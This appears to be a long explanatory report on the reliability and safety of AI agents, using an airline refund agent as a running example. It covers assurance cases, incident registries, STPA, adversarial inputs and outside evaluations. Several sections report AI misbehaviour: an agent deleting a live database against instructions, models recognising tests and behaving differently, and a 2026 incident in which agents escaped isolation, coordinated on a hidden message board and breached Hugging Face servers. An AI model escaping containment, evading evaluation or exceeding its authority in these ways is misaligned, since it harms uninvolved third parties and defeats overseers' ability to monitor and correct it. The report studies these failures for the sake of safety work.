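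The number of disengagements depends partly on the test driver, since a cautious one will often take over where no crash would have followed. It also depends on the route, and Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco. The airline would have the same problem if it judged its agent by how often staff overrule it.

### Incident registries

Public registries collect reports of failures from many organisations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents, all of which became public between 2022 and 2026. In one, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing.

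In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24 per cent) involved actual harm. That percentage depends mainly on how events become public. Across the whole registry, only 5 of the 285 vulnerability reports and research demonstrations involved harm, compared with 179 of the 202 attacks and failures in real use. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the 24 per cent to 40. The percentage doesn't measure the risk of using an agent, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. Harm was more common in records of fully autonomous systems (54 per cent) than in those of assistants (8 per cent), but far more of the assistant records were vulnerability reports or demonstrations, so the difference doesn't show that autonomy caused the harm.

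A registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared theirs with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in the data an agent reads. The registry includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of them harmful, and InjecAgent tests no such cases. The airline could use such records to check whether its own failure analysis covers each mechanism. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have affected which events they collected and how they classified them.

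To estimate failure rates, researchers would need records that also include exposure, software versions and repairs. Pan and colleagues say no such public collection exists for agents, so for now the airline's best source is its own log.

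## Arguing and judging that a system is reliable enough

Someone at the airline has to decide whether the refund agent may go live, based on test results, design documents and logs. An assurance case combines this evidence into one written argument that the system meets a stated claim in its operating envelope. When the claim concerns safety, engineers call the document a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note their long use in safety-critical industries. Pan and colleagues propose a "reliability case" of the same kind, which also lists the events that would make it outdated.

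The airline needs its own case, even if the model's supplier has written one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It does not propose this for companies that build products on those models, and a supplier's case would not cover refunds anyway.

### A case for the refund agent

A case has three parts. The claim is the statement that the airline wants to rely on, the evidence is what its engineers have observed, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the airline has tested the agent on 19,400 requests. Its case might look like this:

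| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in at most 1 in 100 requests | The test requests are a random sample of real ones, and staff recognise wrong answers | 140 wrong answers |
| Wrong refunds in at most 1 in 1,000 | The same, and staff worked out each refund before seeing the agent's figure | 9 wrong refunds |
| Disclosures in at most 1 in 1,000,000 | The booking tool opens only verified customers' records, whatever the agent asks for | Separate tests of the agent and the tool; a review of every other route to customer data |
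| Handovers in at most 10 per cent | The test requests are a random sample of real ones | 1,550 handovers, or 8 per cent |

The numbers of wrong answers and wrong refunds are low enough to support their limits with 95 per cent confidence. The disclosure limit is different, because by the zero-failure bound it would take 3 million clean requests. The engineers can get round this by splitting the disclosure rate, d, into parts:

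d ≤ a × b + r

Here a is the share of requests in which the agent tries to open a booking without the required identity check, b is the probability that the tool allows the attempt, and r is the rate of disclosures by any other route.

If the agent attempts no forbidden calls in 3,700 requests, the probability a that it attempts one on a given request is at most 1 in 1,000. If engineers send 37,000 forbidden calls directly to the tool and it refuses them all, the probability b that it accepts one is at most 1 in 10,000. Each limit has 97.5 per cent confidence, so both hold together with at least 95 per cent confidence. The product a × b is at most 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the airline's limit. Testing the tool is also inexpensive because it doesn't use the language model.

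This works only because the restriction is outside the agent. Pan and colleagues want to turn an agent's operating procedure into permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive. An instruction such as "never open a booking before the identity check" might reduce a, but b would still be 1.

No practical test can measure the remaining quantity, r. The engineers can show that the agent starts each conversation with an empty memory, that no other tool gives it customer data, and that its replies go only to the customer who wrote in. A reviewer can confirm each of these in the configuration. Whether these restrictions keep r below 9 in 10 million is a judgment, and the engineers should label it as one in the case.

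### How an assessor attacks it

An assessor's job is to look for ways the claim could be false even if the evidence is correct. The operating envelope is a good place to start. The assessor could draw 1,000 requests from last week's live traffic and find that 30 concern tickets bought through travel agents, which the envelope excludes. That would be about 300 requests a day. If ordinary code sends them all to staff, the reliability case still holds. If the agent has to recognise them itself and misses one in ten, it handles about 30 requests a day of a kind that nobody tested.

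The assessor would then ask whether the pieces of evidence could share a fault. The agent and the booking tool both rely on the identity service. Suppose that once in 100,000 requests this service attaches one customer's verification to another customer's conversation. The agent would open the wrong booking, the tool would approve it, and the disclosure rate would be ten times the limit. The 37,000 calls to the tool would not reveal this fault, because the engineers labelled every call correctly. The 3,700 requests would have less than a 4 per cent chance of including any such mix-up. These mix-ups belong in r, but the engineers left them out of their list of other routes.

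The case should also name, in advance, an observation that would make the airline withdraw a claim. A disclosure is a poor choice because it harms a customer and wouldn't prove much. An agent exactly at its limit has a 26 per cent chance of at least one disclosure in 30 days. A forbidden attempt that the tool allows is more useful. If the claims about a and b are true, the agent makes at most about 300 forbidden attempts in 30 days, and the chance that the tool allows any of them is at most 3 per cent. An audit program could find an allowed attempt by comparing every opened booking with the identity records, and the airline could then stop the agent even if the customer turned out to own the booking.

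Finally, the assessor checks which version the testers ran. If someone added a line to the agent's instructions after the test, the estimate of a and the evidence for the other three limits are out of date, but the tests of the booking tool still count. Splitting the claim therefore makes it less work to renew as well as to test.

### How much risk is tolerable

An assessor can accept every part of the case and still think one disclosure in a million requests is too many. At that rate, a stranger sees the travel plans of about four customers a year, and those customers had no say in accepting the risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the body that advises the US government on science, defines safety as keeping risk below what society tolerates. Risk here combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The study treats setting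 the tolerable level as a matter for engineers, companies, regulators and the public together.

The tolerable level of risk depends on the setting. More risk may be tolerable in a military aircraft than in the same aircraft in commercial use, and the Wright brothers accepted more than any passenger would today. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. The National Academies warn that setting the tolerable level too high harms safety and setting it too low holds back innovation.

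Many industries turn the tolerable level into design rules. Under functional-safety standards, engineers assign each system a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, and a higher level usually requires more redundancy, stricter design limits and more rigorous testing. In the study's examples, traffic lights might need level 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls level 4. The airline's severity classes serve a similar purpose on a small scale.

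The National Academies also point out that a safety case works only if the system operates in conditions like those its designers considered. This is hard to guarantee for a learned system that changes often. The traditional process for safety-critical systems moves in order from requirements to design, testing and operation, so engineers can complete a case before release. Many software teams now develop and release continuously, and each release can invalidate part of the case. According to the study, neither process accounts well for how people cause and prevent accidents.

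### What standards and laws require

The University of York's AMLAS method, published in 2021, gives the most detailed instructions for building a case around a machine-learning component. Habli, who co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, helped develop it. AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, deriving the component's safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a template for the matching part of the argument. The method assumes that somebody else has already worked out the safety requirements for the whole system, and its developers designed it mainly for conventional models trained on labelled examples before release. The airline could use it for the classifier that recognises medical certificates, but it would fit an agent with tools much less well.

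UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, covers the whole system. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists many hazards and pitfalls the case must address. It sets no maximum crash rate, so a manufacturer must choose and defend its own.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and more general. Pan and colleagues use its four functions to organise the work: govern (assign responsibility and control changes), map (describe the setting), measure, and manage. The framework calls for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft method for this. Pan and colleagues summarise its four stages as stating objectives, building evaluations to suit the setting, taking the measurements and questioning the resulting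 evidence. The name refers to treating an assessment as a series of "events", each of which produces data on something the organisation wants to measure. NIST published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. Because each organisation starts from its own objectives, the method can help the airline measure how often its agent fails, but not decide what failure rate is acceptable.

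Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is legally binding, but it too gives no numbers. It requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A refund agent probably falls outside both groups.

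These four can require the airline to record who chose 1 wrong refund in 1,000 as the acceptable rate and what supports that figure, but none of them establishes that the rate is acceptable.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

AI companies have begun to apply the same idea to training, before a model has any users. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Models often use software tools in these runs, so they can do damage during training. Two months earlier, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

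OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

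The documentation would cover training, containment and monitoring. To keep training from rewarding bad behaviour, people and AI agents would review the training tasks and fix any that a model can win by cheating. The developer would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set the levels of this awareness that would block further progress. Engineers would use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, and would record the model's actions in storage that nobody can edit. Monitoring software would look for known kinds of misbehaviour and pause the run if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time.

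*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes who would check the case. An employee outside the team that wrote the case would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team would have to reply. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the research head or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the run. Oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee could read the case, and auditors would get enough access to verify it. If a new problem threatened to invalidate the case, OpenAI would begin its plan for pausing every affected run.

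By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced. It also mentioned that an internal advisory group may review the company's decisions and the board committee may oversee them, but this wording requires neither.

### Who gets to check

The people who hold the veto all work for the company that wants to finish the training run. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact under which it had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls.

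Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why assessors want to work inside a company. Until recently they usually tested a finished model shortly before release, and such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. An outsider with access only to the model can't examine those procedures.

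Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. They would assess four claims: training did not encourage such behaviour, demanding tests do not bring it out, no model attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Support for the third claim depends largely on the fourth, because finding no attempts during internal use is weak evidence if the monitors cannot detect them.

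In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The pilots are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce will see safety-case documents, but its engagement lasts only six weeks, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's terms are better in that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

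Within three weeks the two sides disagreed in public. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of narrowing the evaluation to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that this access covered the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be useful if readers took it to mean that OpenAI had not yet established its claims.

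### Paperwork and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, and its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had presented its work on the case as complete two years earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report of the official inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and had treated the case as a paperwork exercise. About 40 per cent of the hazards were still open when BAE Systems handed the work over, and the case missed the dangers that probably caused the fire.

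Nancy Leveson has since argued that the format itself encourages this. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away the rest. The same objection applies to the refund agent's case, because the team that wrote it also wants to launch the agent.

One response is to bring in independent assessors. The Nimrod case had one, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave criticised it for approving work it had not properly examined. An assessor needs access, time and the ability to refuse approval without losing the next contract.

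Another is to write the doubts into the case, as OpenAI's dissent would. The effect can be large. Suppose the airline's engineers put the disclosure rate at 1 in 10 million but see a 1 per cent chance that their argument has a hole, in which case the rate could be 1 in 10,000. The expected rate is then

0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000011

This figure is just above the limit of 1 in 1,000,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible hole. More tests of the booking tool would barely change it, but an outsider who spent a week looking for something like the identity-service fault could reduce it much more.

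A list of written doubts cannot include dangers that nobody has thought of. This is the central criticism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that lists of worrying scenarios and their warning signs will always be incomplete, and that developers should instead estimate the total risk of an approach and halt it if the risk exceeds the expected benefits. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's guidelines a good list, but similarly doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

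The objection is strongest for systems that might find routes their designers never imagined. It also applies to a total-risk estimate, which has to include those routes too. For the refund agent, the airline can shorten the list of dangers by blocking all connections except a few approved ones. Engineers then have to examine only the approved connections, although a fault in the blocking could still let other connections through.

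The third reply is to state in the case which events make it invalid. The fuel that burned on the Nimrod most probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling, a capability the RAF had added after the aircraft entered service, so some of the thirty years of flying was done before the aircraft had that capability. The airline already has a list of changes that require retesting its agent, but a busy team can ignore a list. The airline could set its release software to block any version whose baseline number differs from the one in the approved case.

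## When a reliable system is still unsafe

The refund agent could meet every limit in its assurance case and still pay thieves, because the airline's policy is to send refunds to any card the customer names. Nancy Leveson has argued for decades that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes an accident at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled it. If any fault occurred in the plant, the program was supposed to sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The computer did this when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. But the reactor had just received a dose of catalyst, and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and released its contents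 into the air, even though every component had worked as specified.

An unreliable system can still be safe if it can stop. Leveson notes that a nuclear power station can rely on shutdown as a main safety measure, while an aircraft in flight often can't. A station that shuts down 20 times a year, mostly because of false alarms, is a poor source of electricity but may be very safe. The equipment that shuts it down must still be reliable, which is why Sizewell B's protection system had a reliability target. Leveson's claim that reliability is "not necessary" for safety therefore applies to the system's main job, and only where there is a safe state to fall back on. For the refund agent, that state is usually a handover to staff.

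Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what a system is for, so they would probably say that the reactor failed, since nobody intended it to release chemicals. Leveson (2020), however, argues in *Safety III* that engineers can build only to what has been specified, and that an intention stated after an accident comes too late. Measuring the reliability of the whole system would not show whether it is safe, because a chemical plant can produce chemicals very reliably while polluting the area around it.

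### The reply from reliability engineers

Accendo Reliability's *Is There Really a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* accepts that a reliable operation can be unsafe and an unreliable one safe, but argues that steadier operation is usually safer because every breakdown creates an unexpected situation that someone has to correct quickly. It relies mainly on studies of industrial plants by Ron Moore. He found that better behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment, can reduce injuries only up to a point, after which a plant has to make its process more reliable to reduce them further. In twelve years of data from a US engineering test centre, injuries also fell along with unplanned downtime. The article warns that such correlations do not prove cause and effect, and good management may explain both the safety and the reliability.

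These figures mostly concern injuries to workers, and Leveson regards workplace safety and product safety as almost entirely different fields. A mechanic can get hurt repairing a broken pump, so fewer breakdowns should mean fewer injuries. The reactor accident involved no such breakdown, so the two sides are largely talking about different accidents. Both have a point about the refund agent, because fewer wrong refunds would mean fewer hurried corrections by staff but wouldn't stop the thieves.

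### Working backwards from the harm

Failure mode and effects analysis starts with a component failure and traces its effects. Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the harm and asks how the people and programs in control could let it happen. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in its surroundings. For the airline, one loss is a customer's money going to a thief. The hazard is that the agent can send a refund to a card that the person owed the money doesn't own.
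2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information comes back. The airline's managers set the agent's policy, the agent instructs the payment system, and staff can stop the agent. Payment records and complaints tell them what has happened.
3. Go through each control action and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur, and write a constraint that prevents it.

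Dobbe lists four kinds of control error, which the airline could use in the third step:

| Control error | Example |
|---|---|
| A missing action | The agent doesn't pay a stranded passenger who needs the money for a hotel |
| An unsafe action | The agent pays a card that a thief has named |
| Wrong timing | Staff freeze a stolen booking after the agent has paid the refund |
| An action that stops too soon or lasts too long | Staff lift the freeze before the owner has replied |

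Leveson traces many accidents to a mismatch between the controller's model of a process and the process itself. The airline's policy treats anyone who knows the surname and booking reference as the customer, but someone else could know both. An analyst who noticed this might require refunds to go only to the card used to buy the ticket, and have the payment system enforce that rule. Customers whose cards had expired would have to ask staff for their refunds.

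STPA doesn't estimate how often thieves collect refunds, but Leveson thinks removing a design error does more for safety than measuring it. Engineers who had foreseen the reactor accident would have made the program open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

### A wrong requirement, faithfully met

In the early American missile programme, engineers designed the counterweights of a silo elevator to help raise a fuelled missile for firing. They had not considered that after a drill the missile would have to come back down still fuelled. On the first attempt, the elevator held the missile until the last five feet, then dropped it and destroyed the silo.

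A protective requirement can also cause an accident. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing but is dangerous in the air, so the Airbus A320's software allowed it only when certain conditions showed that the aircraft had landed. When an A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, those conditions were not met. The software stopped the crew from using reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran into a mound at the end of the runway.

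Requirements for AI systems often omit what happens to people after the model produces its output. Dobbe discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deeply into debt and lost their homes or cars. The process was hardly reliable, given so many wrong accusations, but even a more accurate system would have accused some innocent families. Dobbe argues that the design should have accounted for the effect on them and included a proper way to contest the decision.

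Testing against the requirement can't find this kind of mistake, because the testers use the same requirement to decide what counts as a pass.

### Harm from interactions

Dobbe criticises AI safety research for concentrating on the model and its objective, when safety also depends on the people and institutions around it. One of his examples is software that predicts crime. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police send 60 per cent of their patrols to one. If arrests are proportional to patrols, 60 per cent of arrests will happen there too. A model trained on those arrest records will recommend the same split next year and correctly predict where arrests will happen, so it is reliable even though it helps keep one district over-policed.

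Components can also become dangerous when they are reused in a different system. Leveson describes a navigation unit that worked safely in the Ariane 4 rocket but contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5. The unit was the same, but the new rocket flew a different trajectory.

A fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 involved an interaction between the driver and his car, combining two problems that might each have been tolerable alone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the automated control system had not been designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that the car's design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods.

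The refund agent could contribute to a similar accident. Suppose it sends each refund confirmation to the booking system, which copies all messages to the person who paid. A woman cancels one flight and keeps another, and the confirmation lists the flight she still has. If her violent former partner paid for the tickets, he now knows where she will be, even though the agent and the booking system both met their specifications.

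### Inputs chosen by an adversary

A failure rate is an average over the requests that customers normally send. Suppose one odd wording always makes the agent refund a non-refundable ticket, and it occurs in 1 request in 1,000,000. At 10,000 requests a day, the agent would make one such refund about every 100 days. If somebody posts the wording online and 200 people a day use it, the agent will make 200 wrong refunds a day, which is 20 times the airline's limit, even though the agent itself has not changed.

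Leveson points out that a bird strike is far more likely to cause an accident at Midway Island than at most other airports, so an average over all airports is a poor guide to the risk at Midway. An adversary can deliberately seek out the worst conditions. If each new wording of an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of working, a program that tries 10,000 an hour will succeed after about 100 hours on average.

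A low failure rate on ordinary traffic therefore offers little protection against an adversary. The airline needs safeguards that work no matter what the customer writes, such as a payment system that checks the fare type itself. It can also limit how many requests one person may send.

### Consistent pursuit of the wrong aim

A model could also learn an aim that its developers did not intend and pursue it competently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether failures of advanced AI are more likely to look like this or like random accidents. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

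error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose an agent passes a test with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Then the split is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

Agents A and B from the earlier comparison both have an error of 0.2. A always fails the same requests, so its error is all bias. B fails at random, so its error is 0.04 bias and 0.16 variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for A and 0.8 for B.

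Hägele and colleagues measured how random the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models were, with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 programming problems, and questions about matters such as whether a model would accept being switched off. When the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, their errors generally became more random. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more random.

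The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

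*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes this, arguing that larger models were equally or more consistent in most of the experiments. It also objects to the measure, because a model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance counts as highly incoherent even though it is almost never wrong. The pass–fail formula confirms this, because error-incoherence for a single test equals p, so an agent that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time scores 0.999. In a reply, the "Hot Mess" research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety. Their paper now uses "error-incoherence" where its conference abstract used "incoherence".

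The experiments also leave out the most worrying case, a badly specified training goal. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks had one, and they expect that bias would come to dominate in such cases as models became more capable. Their results are therefore weak evidence that a capable model will not consistently pursue the wrong aim, though they are decent evidence that long tasks produce erratic errors.

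Several common ways to improve reliability reduce only variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Voting and lower temperatures could therefore make an agent with a wrong aim pursue it more dependably. Such an agent would get a perfect score for outcome consistency.

### Models that recognise tests

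Testers might miss a wrong aim if the model behaved well whenever it recognised a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best.

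The models' ability to recognise tests may partly reflect features of the transcripts. Li and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the variation in the models' ratings of real conversations depended on which model had written the replies, and they corrected for it. Because they asked each model directly, the scores show that models can recognise tests when asked, but do not show whether they do so unprompted or act differently as a result.

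There is some evidence that models recognise tests and that this affects their behaviour. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). They also cite Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In other experiments, strengthening or suppressing the internal signals linked to recognising tests changed the models' safety-relevant behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

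The effect on the zero-failure bound is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share r of n tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the upper limit on its failure rate becomes

3/[(1 − r)n]

If the model recognises 90% of the tests (r = 0.9), 3,000 clean results put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, even a million clean results provide no evidence about how it behaves in use. Testers rarely know r, so they can't simply correct for it. Recognition can also bias results the other way, because a model may behave worse if it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

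*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. Running the refund agent in shadow mode on copies of live requests would at least remove the clues in artificial messages, but the agent might still detect that its payments never go through.

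### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and accessed credentials and some internal data.

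Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an outside investigation found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, attributes only about 5 per cent of it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

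OpenAI said that the models were trying to solve the evaluation and had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for the answers. The Washington Examiner reported that the agents used a message board to work out how to get past the evaluation.

Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

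The Hugging Face incident was both a reliability failure and a safety failure. The isolation controls were unreliable because they did not isolate the agents. The agents were also unreliable if the requirement covers unauthorised actions as well as results, and OpenAI calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. A test that recorded only the final score could have counted some of those runs as successes. The incident was a safety failure because the agents damaged the security of a company that had no part in the evaluation.

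An ordinary failure rate would have been a poor guide to this risk. If each of 1,200 agents had a independent 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking, about one would have attacked. About 700 did, in a large common-cause failure, because they shared a model, a task and a way to communicate. The attack also looks more like bias than variance, since hundreds of agents worked in the same direction for days. But one incident isn't enough to show whether bias or variance is the more common cause of failure, and people are much more likely to investigate an organised attack than a confused agent that achieves nothing.

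In Dobbe's terms, the human response also involved an error of timing. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and OpenAI admits that it could have acted sooner on some early signals. The company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and paused some work on new models.

Like the reactor's computer, an agent could follow its instructions exactly and still cause harm, for example by breaking into a real system. If a tester mistakenly entered a real company's address instead of a practice target's, an agent that did its job correctly would attack that company, and a more reliable agent would make the harm more certain.

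Outsiders have limited means of checking OpenAI's conclusion. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at the company. Their agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. If training did reinforce it, stronger isolation would not remove the cause.

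## How limiting capability differs from improving reliability

A developer whose agents have broken into another company's systems can respond in several ways. Training the agents to keep to their tasks improves reliability. Tightening their permissions and network access reduces their authority. Building a model that is worse at hacking reduces capability.

| Lever | What it changes | Refund agent | Advanced model |
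|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the system can do | The supplier trains the model without material on malicious software | The developer filters training data, makes the model unlearn a subject or limits training |
| Authority | What the system may do here | A $50 refund cap; access to one customer's booking | No internet connection; a list of approved tools |
| Reliability | How dependably the system does its job | A currency check; handing over doubtful cases | Training to stay within authorised targets |

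These measures differ in how well they survive theft of the model. If a thief copies the model and runs it on his own computers, the refund cap and network restrictions no longer apply, because they were never part of the model. The copy keeps good habits from training, but the thief can train them away. It also lacks any knowledge the original never acquired, unless the thief teaches it.

### Refusals and other borderline cases

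A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests still has the ability to carry them out. Refusal is a safety function with its own failure rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which use prompts designed to get round refusals. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent.

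An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests will fail however often they are repeated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore includes a test in which an attacker gets n attempts and adjusts its approach after each answer. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt, which is pass^k with the attacker choosing the runs. These tests leave out the classifiers that screen requests in the live service, so attacking the live service would be harder.

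Taking away a tool is another borderline case. Without web search, a model can't look up a dangerous procedure, so limiting its authority also reduces what the whole system can do. Restricting access to a model leaves its abilities intact but keeps most users from using them. It counts here as capability limitation because the effect on those users is the same as if the model lacked the abilities.

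### Where a developer can limit capability

| Stage | Measure | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Leave dangerous material out of the data | Supplying the material later |
| During training | Cap the computation, or pause | Resuming, or another developer continuing |
| After training | Make the model unlearn a subject | A little further training |
| Release | Publish a weaker version | Theft of the stronger one |
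| Use | Restrict who can reach the ability | Jailbreaks and stolen accounts |

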